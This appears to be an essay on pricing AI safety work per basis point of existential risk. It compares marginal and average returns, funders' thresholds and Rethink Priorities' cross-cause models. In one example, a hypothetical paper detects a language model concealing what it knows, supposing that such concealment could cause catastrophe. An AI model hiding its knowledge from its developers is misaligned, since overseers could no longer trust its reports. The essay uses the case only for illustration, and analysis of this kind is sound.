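For d = 5%, the bracket equals 0.074, so 1% more effort removes 0.074% of the remaining risk. Hazem puts the field's total at about 15,000 quality-adjusted researcher-years. If the remaining risk is 10%, or 1,000 basis points, one more researcher-year removes 1,000 × 0.074 / 15,000, or about 0.005 basis points. At $100,000 per researcher-year, near the middle of Sempere's range, removing one basis point costs about $20 million.

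To compare this with the average, suppose the field began ten doublings ago, with about 15 researcher-years. The risk would then have been 16.7%, and the field would since have reduced it by 670 basis points for $1.5 billion, or $2.2 million per basis point. So the average dollar spent so far reduced risk nine times as much as the next one will.

The price also depends on how much risk remains. The table uses the same 15,000 researcher-years and $100,000 salary, with forecasts that Hazem cites.

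| Chance of AI catastrophe | Whose estimate | Cost per basis point at 5% per doubling | At 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction | $530 million | $260 million |
| 3% | Experts in the same forecasting tournament | $68 million | $33 million |
| 5% | Median of 2,778 AI researchers | $41 million | $20 million |
| 25% | The forecasting group Samotsvety, in 2022 | $8 million | $4 million |

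Hazem originally used a figure of 0.75% and attributed it to Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate was 25%, and that a January 2026 timeline forecast Hazem had cited didn't exist. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not double-checked the 0.75%. The correction multiplies the estimated value of a safety career by 33. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warns that other numbers in it may be wrong.

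The model also adjusts for experience and replaceability. A graduate's 3.6 years before AGI arrives count as only 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, because beginners produce less. Hazem then keeps 30% of this, guessing a 70% chance that someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job. The formula above would give such a graduate a risk reduction of about 0.006 basis points if the risk is 25%, and 0.0002 if it is 0.75%.

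The true returns may differ considerably from the convenient assumption that each doubling of effort yields the same benefit. A young field may not have found its easy problems yet. Progress could also require a large organisation that can do what no individual could, in which case the hundredth researcher would add more than the tenth. The formula also breaks down at zero effort, so the average return depends on when the modeller assumes the field began.

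The result of a comparison can depend on whether it values the next dollar or a later one. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared AI safety with preparing for a collapse of the electricity supply. With one author's inputs, preparing for the collapse had a 99% chance of being the better use of the next dollar, but about a 50% chance for the 30 millionth.

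Some public estimates don't distinguish average from marginal effectiveness. *Introducing Impact List* describes a website, launched in July 2026, that ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do. Language models did most of the research. The site prices AI safety by the cost of a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe, which it put at $1.2 million that month, or $120 million per basis point. Its creator acknowledges that the site doesn't yet separate average from marginal effectiveness.

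### Working through intermediate goals

A project might improve the future by reducing the risk of catastrophe, or by making governments wiser in worlds that survive anyway. In 2026 an adviser to AI safety donors proposed a unit that covers both. The adviser set the expected value of the future at 100 points and the value of a future in which the Sun explodes today at 0. Raising the expected value from 100 to 101 is a "1% future-improvement". A donation opportunity scores 1x if it improves the future at a rate of 1% per $5 billion.

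To convert this into basis points, suppose there is a 40% chance that AI takes over, and that a future ruled by such an AI is worth nothing. All the value then lies in the other 60%. Cutting the risk by one percentage point raises 60% to 61%, an improvement of 1/60, or 1.67%. A basis point is a hundredth of that, 0.0167%, and at $5 billion per 1% it costs

0.0167 × $5 billion = $83 million

So 1x means $83 million per basis point. This price is $50 million divided by the estimated chance of avoiding takeover, so it would be $56 million at a 10% risk of takeover and $250 million at 80%. A pessimist should pay more for a basis point because, on their estimate, the future has a lower expected value to begin with, so the same reduction in risk increases that value by a larger proportion.

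The adviser's illustration for AI safety nonprofits runs as follows, with some placeholder numbers:

1. A year of work by all these nonprofits reduces the chance of takeover by 0.8 percentage points, which is worth 0.8 × 1.67, or 1.33%.
2. It also makes the future 0.6% better if there is no takeover, for a total of about 2%.
3. The nonprofits spend $1 billion a year, so on average they achieve 2% per $1 billion, or 10x.
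4. Giving them 1% more money, $10 million, would increase their effect by only 0.1%, because the best projects and people already have funding.
5. The extra money therefore buys 0.1% of 2%, or 0.002%, for $10 million. That is 1% per $5 billion, or 1x.

The average dollar here is 10 times as effective as the marginal dollar, close to the factor of 9 in the doubling example. The adviser thinks the ratio is generally between 1.5 and 50. Nobody has measured the 0.1% in step 4, and an error in it could easily move a project from well above a funder's minimum to well below it.

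Intermediate goals are useful when a project's effect on risk is too remote to guess. Another example is a $50 million political campaign fund for AI safety. If a permanently excellent US policy on AI would cut the chance of takeover by 30 percentage points, and the fund gets the country 0.1% of the way there, then the fund reduces risk by 0.03 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.05%, and the fund scores 5x on average.

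This division of labour lets an evaluator decide once what excellent policy is worth and use the answer for every policy project. When two projects serve the same goal, the goal's value cancels out of the comparison, so the evaluator only has to judge which project advances it further per dollar. But a comparison between a policy project and a technical one also depends on the values of the two goals. The adviser has a private list of these values and can't publish it, so outsiders have to take them on trust.

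### What a funder should pay

One way to judge whether $83 million is a good price for a basis point is to estimate what the risk reduction is worth to the people it protects. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, people should be willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP each year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

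At that rate, reducing risk by one basis point is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the US population. A philanthropist who used this as a funding bar would accept almost any proposal and soon run out of money.

A limited budget produces a far lower bar. A fund with $1 billion might choose among three groups of projects. The first can remove 20 basis points of risk at $10 million each, the second 16 at $50 million each, and the third many more at $200 million each. Everything in the first two groups costs exactly $1 billion, so the fund's bar is $50 million per basis point. This holds even if the fund believes that every basis point is worth $340 billion, because money spent above the bar would have bought more elsewhere. If another donor adds $1 billion, the fund can start on the third group and the bar rises to $200 million. The bar depends on how much money there is and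 what else it could buy, as with Sempere's headphones.

People often mix up the two questions. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy said in an interview that the organisation had estimated a cost of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. Commenters on *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01* (2021) pointed out that she was describing research to speed up the response to new pathogens, so the figure is not the very generous bar for AI safety that it appears to be. Open Philanthropy wanted a conservative example of something that could absorb a lot of money, so that it could compare reducing existential risk with its work on global health. It considered AI safety more cost-effective than the pathogen research.

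Linch Zhang, one of the judges of the 15 documents, answered the question as a funder with a limited budget would. In November 2021 he was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point if the estimate was robust, and would pay up to $300 million if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion per basis point, he leaned against funding a project but thought it deserved research and seed money in case more donors came along. He was against funding projects at well above $10 billion per basis point.

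Zhang started from a project he declined to name, which people had rejected and then come to support within a few years. He used its cost-effectiveness to estimate the bar for funding, then adjusted for his optimism about the project and for how much money might arrive later. A friend divided all the available funds by the remaining risk, applied a discount because marginal projects are worse than average ones, and got a similar or slightly smaller number.

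Another respondent estimated $34 million to $340 million using what they called "a wrong method". They assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as saving a life for $4,250, then multiplied the resulting cost per life by the 800,000 lives in a basis point. The estimate depends on that assumption about the fund and is no evidence for it. Zhang was somewhat reassured that other people had reached numbers similar to his. In 2022, however, he called his estimates "very not robust" and worried that others would build on them until the repetition looked like evidence. By then he saw more reasons to raise the figures than to lower them.

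Sempere tried to set lower and upper limits on the cost of reducing existential risk. For the lower limit, he imagined that the people working to reduce the risk spent all their money, $3 billion to $15 billion, and eliminated the whole risk, which he put at 7–30%. That would be an excellent outcome, and it works out at about $5.4 million per basis point of risk, so a funder should be eager to take a project at that price.

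For the upper limit, Sempere imagined the largest effort humanity could plausibly make, in which 10 to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years at wages of $20,000 to $200,000 and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. Using the geometric mean of each range, this costs about $32 trillion, or $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points of risk. An approach that costs more than that per basis point couldn't solve the problem even with an effort of that size. Sempere admits that a limit for humanity doesn't strictly apply to a small donor, but he would still treat such a price as a sign of gross inefficiency.

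The two limits are not quite comparable because $5.4 million is a mean and $3 billion is a median. The means are $5.4 million and $6.6 billion, and the medians are $4.2 million and $3.2 billion.

| Bar or benchmark | Price per basis point | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's lower limit | $5.4 million | Fund anything this cheap |
| Sempere's estimate for the whole field (median) | $27 million | Fund anything cheaper than ordinary safety research |
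| 1x on the future-improvement scale | $83 million | A unit for comparing projects |
| Zhang, 2021 | $100 million | Fund if the estimate is robust |
| Zhang, 2021 | $1 billion | Seed money and research only |
| Sempere's upper limit | $3 billion | Reject anything dearer |
| Open Philanthropy's pathogen research | $20 billion | Compare with global health |

Sempere's limits are almost three orders of magnitude apart, so they can identify only extreme cases. The thresholds also go out of date. The donors' adviser suggests that a dollar of this community's money in 2021 might have been worth four dollars in 2026, which would raise Zhang's $100 million to $400 million.

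Such prices are worth recalculating before quoting them. Sempere reports that Rethink Priorities' default assumptions imply a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, which he converts to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, which would make the cost $133 million to $333 million per basis point. At least one of the reported numbers must be wrong, and the error is large enough to move the project from the top of the table to the middle.

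### One paper

A field-wide average can't distinguish between papers that cost the same. At $27 million per basis point, every $500,000 paper gets an estimate of 0.019 basis points, regardless of its quality, because the calculation depends only on cost. To assess a particular paper, the evaluator has to multiply the estimates for each step.

Take the invented paper on detecting when a language model conceals what it knows, with a second team six months behind. An evaluator might guess as follows:

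- There is a 10% chance that a model's concealment would otherwise lead to a catastrophe.
- The method has a 50% chance of still working on a model that capable.
- The developer has a 20% chance of using it.
- There is a 10% chance that a warning leads the developer to prevent the disaster.
- Because the other team would soon have published the same result, only 11% of the benefit counts.

The product is 0.00011, or 1.1 basis points, which would be worth about $92 million at 1x. None of the five guesses looks extravagant, but someone who thinks each is three times too high would divide the product by 3⁵, or 243, and get 0.0045 basis points, worth about $380,000. If the paper costs $500,000, it is well worth funding by the first estimate but not by the second.

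Sempere's top-down estimate, that the entire field had reduced risk by 1 to 200 basis points, is a useful check here. The first evaluator's guesses imply that publishing a single paper six months early did as much as the whole field at the low end of that range. Even at the high end, 180 such papers would account for all the field had achieved. The evaluator should either lower the guesses or explain why this paper is exceptional. GovAI's printed figure of 52 basis points has a similar problem, since it would make one centre responsible for at least a quarter of the field's achievement.

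Sempere thought that working out a path to impact might take too long for a small grant, but hoped that evaluators could reuse templates. He expected purely relative estimates to remain the better tool for minor decisions. A funder choosing between two papers on detecting concealment, for example, can leave out the first guess in the list, and perhaps the third and fourth, because those guesses are about the same for both papers.

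### Research that makes things worse

Every estimate so far has assumed that research either helps or does nothing. Sempere counted only the positive effects of the AI safety community, but acknowledged that its total effect might be negative. Safety advocates may attract people who want power by arguing that AI will be powerful. The community also played a part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he suggests that their success attracted less scrupulous imitators such as Mistral and Inflection AI.

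Research results can do harm more directly. In the comments on Hazem's model, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. He suggested, with less confidence, that work on today's models may also crowd out theory that would matter more for superhuman ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, argued that even worthless research is harmful because it uses up attention, and that researchers who exaggerate their progress give others false hope.

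The simplest way to include this is to give the effect a chance of being negative. In reply to Dickens, Hazem suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of the field reduces risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it increases risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then

0.9 × 10% − 0.1 × 10% = 8%

A 10% chance of harm lowers the value of safety work by only a fifth in Hazem's estimate, because Hazem assumed the harm would be no larger than the benefit. The harm would have to be nine times as large as the benefit to cancel it. Another commenter on the same post quoted Rethink Priorities' default settings for a small AI project, which are less favourable. The project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and any effect it does have is 30% likely to be bad. The overall chance is therefore 2.5% for a good outcome and 1.1% for a bad one.

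An evaluator can also estimate a paper's harm from how much it speeds up AI. Suppose that each additional year of preparation before advanced AI arrives would reduce the risk by one percentage point. Bringing AI forward by a day then adds 100/365, or about 0.27, basis points of risk. On the optimistic guesses above, the invented paper would do more harm than good if it sped up AI by more than four days. On the pessimistic guesses, 24 minutes would be enough. Nobody can estimate one paper's effect on the arrival of AI that precisely, so an evaluator may not know whether a paper with a small expected benefit does more good than harm.

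Negative effects also make cost per basis point useless for ranking projects. If one $10 million project adds 1 basis point of risk and another adds 10, their costs per basis point reduced are −$10 million and −$1 million. The first project ranks better if lower is better, but worse if the evaluator ignores the sign. Ranking by basis points reduced per dollar correctly places the first project above the second, since it adds less risk for the same money.

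Sempere saw a few ways for a funder to handle the risk of harm. The funder can stick to topics that seem robustly good, such as studying the internal workings of models, although such research can still advertise how powerful AI could be. The funder can also accept a lower expected value, or conclude that AI already gets so much attention that a little more makes no difference. *Introducing Impact List* gives donations for AI capabilities a negative value and donations for AI safety a positive one, so its categories don't fit a safety paper that also advances capabilities.

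Dickens doubted that adjusting the inputs was the right response. He thought people shouldn't start a career in AI safety unless they could explain why earlier safety work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. A funder could ask applicants the same thing, and might learn more from their answers about whether the work would help or do harm than from adding another parameter.

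## Comparing alignment funding with other causes

A funder that supports only AI safety can compare its projects in basis points, but one that also pays for malaria nets or better conditions for chickens needs a unit that covers all of them. Rethink Priorities published its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model for this purpose in 2023. The model expresses the value of work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk in DALYs averted per $1,000. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a newer model to divide donations between causes.

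### One run of the 2023 model

The user gives a range for each of a project's inputs, such as its cost, and the program simulates the project 150,000 times. For a project meant to reduce existential risk, a run goes roughly like this:

1. The program draws a value for every input from its range. Each draw is independent of the others.
2. It draws at random whether the project works, does nothing or backfires.
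3. It works out whether a catastrophe happens in the coming decades, with and without the project.
4. It counts how many years of human life the project added or removed, and divides by the cost.

In most runs the project makes no difference, because it fails, no catastrophe was coming, or the catastrophe happens anyway. The modellers could have skipped the second step and multiplied every result by the chance of success. The average would be the same, but users wouldn't see how often the money achieves nothing.

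In the model, a project changes the level of risk for only a few decades, so its main benefit is getting humanity through a dangerous period. By default, the program counts only the next 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. Users who choose a longer timespan can let people spread to other stars.

In this model, alignment research is one way to reduce extinction risk. A separate module for research projects covers only research that improves spending on global health and animal welfare. Suppose a study persuades donors to move $10 million from a charity that averts 10 DALYs per $1,000 to one that averts 15. The study is worth 50,000 DALYs, minus what its own budget could have achieved. The module has no equivalent calculation for a paper whose value depends on whether an AI company uses the result.

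### An example with the default odds

According to a user who quoted the default settings, a very large AI alignment project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, the effect is 70% likely to be good and 30% likely to be bad, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. The project therefore has a 1.89% chance of helping and a 0.81% chance of doing harm.

Suppose such a project costs $10 billion. If it works, it lowers the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, and if it backfires, it raises the chance by 3. The expected reduction is

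0.0189 × 10 − 0.0081 × 3 = 0.165 percentage points

or 16.5 basis points. What this is worth in DALYs depends on how much of the future the user counts.

| What extinction would cost | Expected life-years lost | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 more years for each of 8 billion people | 320 billion | 53 |
| 1,000 years with a population of 8 billion | 8 trillion | 1,300 |
| The same, plus a 1 in 1,000 chance of a future in space with a million times as many life-years | 8 quadrillion | 1.3 million |

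A charity that saves a life for $5,000 averts 8 DALYs per $1,000 if the person has 40 years left. The same AI project is therefore about 7 times as cost-effective as this charity in the first row and about 165,000 times in the last.

### Why 150,000 runs are not enough

The average in the last row is easy to calculate by hand but hard to estimate by simulation. In a simulation of 150,000 runs, the project would prevent extinction about 284 times and cause it about 36 times. Only one in a thousand of those 320 runs would involve a future in space, so about 73% of simulations would contain no such run and give an estimate near 1,300. About 24% would include a run in which the project saves a future in space, and would give at least 5 million. Around 3% would include one in which the project destroys such a future, and would give minus 5 million. None of these estimates is close to the true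 average of 1.3 million, and reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 80 million runs.

Rethink Priorities had the same problem with its own inputs. When it allowed for a long future, averages over 150,000 runs switched between positive and negative, and the average stabilized only after billions of runs.

A commenter asked why the team used simulation instead of calculating the distribution directly. Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview of the model, answered for Rethink Priorities that simulation works for almost any model, while a direct calculation might stop working as the model changed. Michael Dickens, who helped build the model, said the team lacked the time to program the alternative, and he later wrote some of the code in his spare time. But a direct calculation would remove only the sampling error. The answer would still depend on the 1 in 1,000 chance of a future in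 space, which is invented here and nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance were one in a million, the last row would fall from 1.3 million to about 2,600.

Rethink Priorities found that two inputs mattered far more than the rest: how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. If people spread at a constant speed in every direction, the space they occupy grows with the cube of time. The total number of life-years is then roughly proportional to

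people per star × speed³ × survival time⁴

Doubling the number of people per star doubles the total. Doubling the speed multiplies it by 8, and doubling the survival time multiplies it by 16.

Because the result depends so much on a few extreme futures, a correlation that the model leaves out could reverse it. In the example, 30% of the project's effects are harmful in every kind of future. Suppose the figure is instead 90% in the rare futures where people settle space, perhaps because very fast AI progress makes both settlement and backfiring more likely. The overall share barely changes, from 30% to 30.06%, but the project's value falls from 1.3 million DALYs per $1,000 to about −370,000. Rethink Priorities says risk reduction could look massively harmful if, for example, backfiring were linked to fast settlement. It had no particular reason to believe in such a link, but the possibility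 made it hesitant to accept the model's results.

### Arguments about the defaults

Some commenters thought the default settings undervalued work on existential risk. One estimated that they did so by a factor of more than 10²⁰, because the model ignored what advanced technology could do with the resources of space. Another replied that a future that large requires the risk of extinction to stay close to zero for a very long time. He also pointed out that the model ignores any long-term effects of health and animal charities, so extending the period it covers raises only the estimated value of existential risk work.

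Another complaint was that a project costing over $8 billion should have more than a 3% chance of success. Rethink Priorities replied that alignment may be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that the money isn't needed. It added that even if the problem is between these extremes, someone still has to persuade AI developers to adopt the solution. But it agreed that it was odd for the large project to be more likely to fail than a small one.

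A commenter noticed that preventing natural disasters was estimated to be about as cost-effective as work on AI alignment, although natural disasters are much less likely to cause extinction. Much of the estimated value came from preventing smaller disasters, but the team mainly responded that people should put "very little trust" in the defaults. The team had planned to provide authoritative numbers but couldn't agree on them.

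Correcting Sempere's conversion gave a cost of $133 million to $333 million per basis point of existential risk, assuming that the large AI project removes 0.6 percentage points of risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. But with the default odds, the project would have to remove about 36 percentage points when it works to average 0.6, and most forecasters think the total risk is lower than 36%. The 0.6% may instead be a share of the existing risk, since the model measures a project's effect as a proportional reduction. If the existing risk is 10%, then 0.6% of it is 6 basis points, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion each.

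### How the 2026 model scores a fund

The newer model compares funds instead of projects. At launch, it covered two funds for global health, three for animal welfare and three for catastrophic risks. The Frontier AI Fund, managed by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, represents AI safety. The fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and gave $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*. These organisations work on communications, advocacy and training as well as research, so the fund's score is not an estimate for alignment research alone.

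For each fund, Rethink Priorities estimates what $1 million achieves in six periods, from the next five years to everything after 500 years. It does this for eight attitudes to risk, which gives a grid of 48 numbers for each type of effect. The user, or Rethink Priorities itself, then supplies a worldview: a set of moral weights, a weight for each period and an attitude to risk. The score for one type of effect is

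score = moral weight × sum over periods of (effect in the period × weight of the period)

The first example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* is a worldview that values only humans, including those in the far future. It assigns a moral weight of 1 to a year of life, 0.8 to a year of disability averted and 0.3 to doubling someone's income for a year. GiveWell's All Grants Fund, which supports global health, saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the ten after that and 65 in the rest of the century. This worldview weights the four periods at 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7, which gives a total of about 12,900. Adding disability and income brings the fund's score to about 20,000.

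The Frontier AI Fund scores 1.1 × 10³⁰, nearly all of it from the period after 500 years. That period has a weight of only 0.1 in the worldview, but the fund would score higher than GiveWell at any weight above about 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

Scores this large depend on the assumption that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. If the annual risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 1,000, preventing extinction now would save about 1,000 years, because that is how much longer humanity could expect to last. If the annual risk later fell to 1 in a million, it would save about a million years. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities said the team adopted this assumption partly because it makes the calculation manageable and partly because it is common among people who work on these risks. She considers the lack of alternatives a weakness.

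The estimated value of funding animal welfare depends just as heavily on moral weights. In one example worldview, preventing a year of suffering is worth 0.4 years of human life for a chicken and 0.1 years for a shrimp. Donors can enter their own weights in Donor Compass, an online quiz based on the model. One commenter objected that the quiz's lowest nonzero option values a shrimp at 0.1% of a human, although a shrimp has only about a millionth as many neurons. Rethink Priorities replied that people with detailed views on this should use the advanced mode.

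### Attitudes to risk

A risk-neutral donor uses the average outcome. The model can also be sceptical of the best outcomes or give extra weight to harm. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* gives the formulas. The "upside sceptical" setting counts everything up to the 97.5th percentile of outcomes in full. Above that, at percentile p, the weight is

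e^(−(ln 100 / 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

which falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and is zero from the 99.9th. The "downside critical" setting multiplies all harms by 5, and a combined setting does both. Other settings shrink gains and magnify losses by more as they get larger.

The table applies four settings to the $10 billion project above. All the project's good outcomes fall in the top 1.89%, and the sceptical setting gives them an average weight of less than 3%.

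| Attitude to risk | Value of the project in basis points |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 16.5 |
| Downside critical | 6.8 |
| Upside sceptical | −2.0 |
| Combined | −12 |

An upside-sceptical donor would reject the project even if it were free. Under the worldview that values only humans, the same is true of all three catastrophic-risk funds in Rethink Priorities' March 2026 data.

| Fund | Risk neutral | Upside sceptical |
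|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell All Grants Fund | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The AI fund is a tenth as good as the biosecurity fund for a risk-neutral donor and about 50 times as bad for a sceptical one. The AI fund's two scores also show how uncertain it is whether the fund does more good than harm. The best few percent of outcomes contribute about 2.8 × 10³¹ to the fund's average effect, and all the others contribute about −2.7 × 10³¹. If the best outcomes were only 4% less valuable, the average would be roughly zero.

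This setting gives almost no value to a 1% chance of preventing extinction but fully counts a 1% chance of causing it. That seems hard to justify if both numbers come from the same guesswork, even though it is reasonable to distrust a forecast of enormous benefits from a small chance of success. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that the 97.5% threshold is a judgment call and that a different threshold would have changed the results.

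### Combining worldviews

Few donors are certain of one worldview, so the model lets them divide their confidence among several. At launch, Rethink Priorities used 14 worldviews for its own fund. Under five of them, which had 30% of the total weight, anything more than 100 years away had no value.

The results depend on how the model combines the worldviews. Suppose a donor with $10 million gives 80% weight to the upside-sceptical view in the table and 20% to the risk-neutral one. A simple method divides the money in the same proportions and gives each share to the fund that scores highest under the corresponding view, so GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million.

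Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages the scores instead and gives all the money to the fund with the highest average. Sentinel Bio gets the full $10 million, because a fifth of 10³¹ is far more than any score GiveWell can get. Averaging does not favour the AI fund, whose average is positive only if the donor gives the risk-neutral view more than 96% of the weight. The threshold for Sentinel Bio is about 4%.

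The launch model included up to nine methods. Some imitate bargaining by treating worldviews as delegates who must agree on a budget. Rethink Priorities says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it favours the bargaining methods because they stop one extreme view from taking all the money. It runs each method separately and then takes a weighted average of the resulting budgets.

Each method allocates the money $2 million at a time. After each step, the program lowers the score of any fund that received money, since its best opportunities have probably already been funded. Rethink Priorities gives an example with a $100 million budget, steps of $10 million and only the risk-neutral worldview. In that example, Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and the nuclear fund gets $40 million. The AI fund gets nothing in this example or any other in the same guide.

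### The AI fund's share

AI safety did better in the allocation that Rethink Priorities adopted on 18 May 2026, which assumes a hypothetical total budget of $200 million. Commenters said that 46% would go to animal welfare, about 2.5 times as much as to global health. That leaves about 36% for AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk together, so the Frontier AI Fund would get at most $72 million. The first round distributed just over $700,000 in total, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*.

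Rethink Priorities is less confident in the split among the three catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the allocation. The split depends on how much of the total extinction risk comes from each source, and small changes to those shares can move a lot of money.

The launch model's adjustment for AI risk affects the results less than one might expect. If AI causes a catastrophe in ten years, a health charity's later benefits never arrive, so the model reduced the scores of all the funds that don't work on AI by 40%. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, chose that figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. When a commenter questioned giving 46% to animal welfare while AI is advancing so fast, Davis answered that even a 90% reduction would not move much more money to AI, and would lower the total for catastrophic risks because it would also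 apply to biosecurity and nuclear work.

In the table's risk-neutral scores, Sentinel Bio still scores six times as high as the AI fund after a 40% reduction, and about the same after a 90% reduction. For an upside-sceptical donor, the AI fund's score is negative, so lowering the other funds' scores can't make it worth supporting. A donor's attitude to risk therefore affects the case for the AI fund much more than the chance that AI makes other charities pointless.

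By November 2026, Rethink Priorities had replaced the single reduction with a separate multiplier for each fund, which can also be above 1 if AI is likely to make that fund's work more effective. It had also cut the number of combining methods to six and separated the possibility that a fund's effects fade from the possibility that nobody can tell whether they are good or bad. The changes should make it easier to see why two people disagree, but they also require guessing more numbers. Rethink Priorities is preparing a detailed analysis of how sensitive the allocation is to its inputs.

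### Who supplied the numbers

Rethink Priorities asks the funds for data where it can and otherwise makes its own estimates. It also consults fund managers about how quickly their funds would run out of good opportunities. Even where people can count results, this involves a lot of guesswork. In the comments on the first distribution, Duffy explained how she had estimated the number of hens that a dollar helps through The Humane League's campaigns against cages:

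- An outside evaluator had estimated 2 to 44 hens per dollar, which has an average of 14 as a lognormal distribution.
- The charity itself reported 2 hens per dollar. Duffy multiplied this by 6 to 15 to allow for how much sooner the hens left their cages, then reduced the result by 70% because the next dollar probably achieves less than past dollars did. That gives 3.6 to 9.
- She gave the two estimates equal weight and got an average of 10.

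Duffy called the 70% "a rough guess". She didn't apply it to the outside evaluator's figure, which is also an average of past spending. A commenter thought this figure needed some reduction too, though a smaller one because it was more recent. Applying the full 70% to it would make the combined estimate about 5. While checking her work, Duffy found a typo in the published range, which gave the upper end as 22 hens instead of 29.

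Nobody can count extinctions prevented, so much less evidence supports the AI fund's estimate. Outsiders also have less information to check it against, because Longview offers its report on the fund's grants only to people considering donating more than $100,000.

Longview and three other organisations whose funds are in the model have given money to Rethink Priorities, which discloses these grants and says it analyses the funds independently. Nick Laing, a commenter who praised the project overall, was more worried about the researchers' backgrounds. He thought too many had worked on animal welfare or catastrophic risks and too few on global health, and that this could affect hundreds of small judgments.

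Davis replied for Rethink Priorities that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, and that Rethink Priorities had published its assumptions for this reason. He added that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that people who worry about bias should point to specific inputs they consider wrong. This is a good answer for the moral weights, which anyone can inspect and change, but a weaker one for the AI fund, because outsiders who doubt the fund's score can't see the grants it is supposed to describe.

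### The case for and against one unit

The main argument for a common unit is that funders who support several causes already compare them, usually without saying how. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of effective altruism's research on priorities in 2025 compared projects across causes. A model shows which assumptions a decision depends on, so other people can change those assumptions and see the effect. For example, without a calculation it isn't obvious that a promising AI project looks harmful to someone who is sceptical about the best outcomes.

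One argument against using a common unit is that it hides how little the causes have in common. Scores of 10³⁰ for AI safety and 20,000 for GiveWell are both in years of human life, but GiveWell's score comes from estimates of what its grants achieve within decades, while the AI score is mostly a guess about the next million years. Some moral views also can't be expressed in a common unit. Someone who thinks it is wrong to impose a risk of extinction on others, whatever the benefits, has no exchange rate between that risk and the benefits. Rethink Priorities calls its versions of such theories proxies for what the theories would recommend.

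The calculation may also add less than it seems to, because the split between causes can simply repeat the weights that somebody chose at the start. In one of Rethink Priorities' examples, worldviews that favour catastrophic risks have 45% of the weight, those that favour animals have 40%, and one that favours GiveWell has 15%. The simple method of dividing the money gives the causes exactly those shares, and the cost-effectiveness estimates affect only which funds get the money within each cause. Bargaining and averaging use the estimates more, but averaging can let the most extreme estimate determine the whole split.

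A funder choosing only between alignment projects can avoid much of this, because the value of the future cancels out of the comparison, but the funder's attitude to risk still matters. Suppose the alternative to the $10 billion project costs the same, has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 10 percentage points, and can't backfire. It is worth 10 basis points, so a risk-neutral funder should prefer the original project, which is worth 16.5. A funder who gives harms five times the weight of benefits should choose the safer project, because the original is then worth only 6.8.

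## How errors in the inputs affect a ranking

If one project's estimate is 10 basis points and another's is 5, the first project may be twice as good, or the evaluator may have guessed too high. The gap needed to be good evidence that one project is better depends on how many guesses went into the two estimates and how uncertain each guess is.

The adviser to AI safety donors who proposed the future-improvement scale has a rule for working this out. Call an input uncertain by a factor of q if there is a 50% chance that its true value lies between the median divided by q and the median times q. (A 90% interval is much wider. A factor of 3 on the 50% measure becomes a factor of about 15.) If the input has a lognormal distribution, ln q is 0.67 times the standard deviation of its logarithm. Multiplying inputs means adding their logarithms, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities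 is the sum of their variances. So a product of inputs with factors q, r and so on is uncertain by a factor Q, where

ln Q = √((ln q)² + (ln r)² + …)

For n inputs with the same factor q, this simplifies to Q = q^√n. Four inputs each uncertain by a factor of 1.3 give an estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.3², or about 1.7.

To compare two such projects, we divide one estimate by the other. Dividing subtracts the logarithms of the estimates but adds their variances, so the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 1.7^√2, or about 2.1. If the first project looks 2.1 times as good as the second, the 50% interval for the true ratio runs from 1 to 4.4. There is a 25% chance that the true ratio is below 1, so there is a 75% chance that the first project is better.

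| Uncertainty of each of four inputs | Uncertainty of each estimate | Lead needed for a 75% chance of being better | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Factor of 2 | 4 | 7.1 | 41 |
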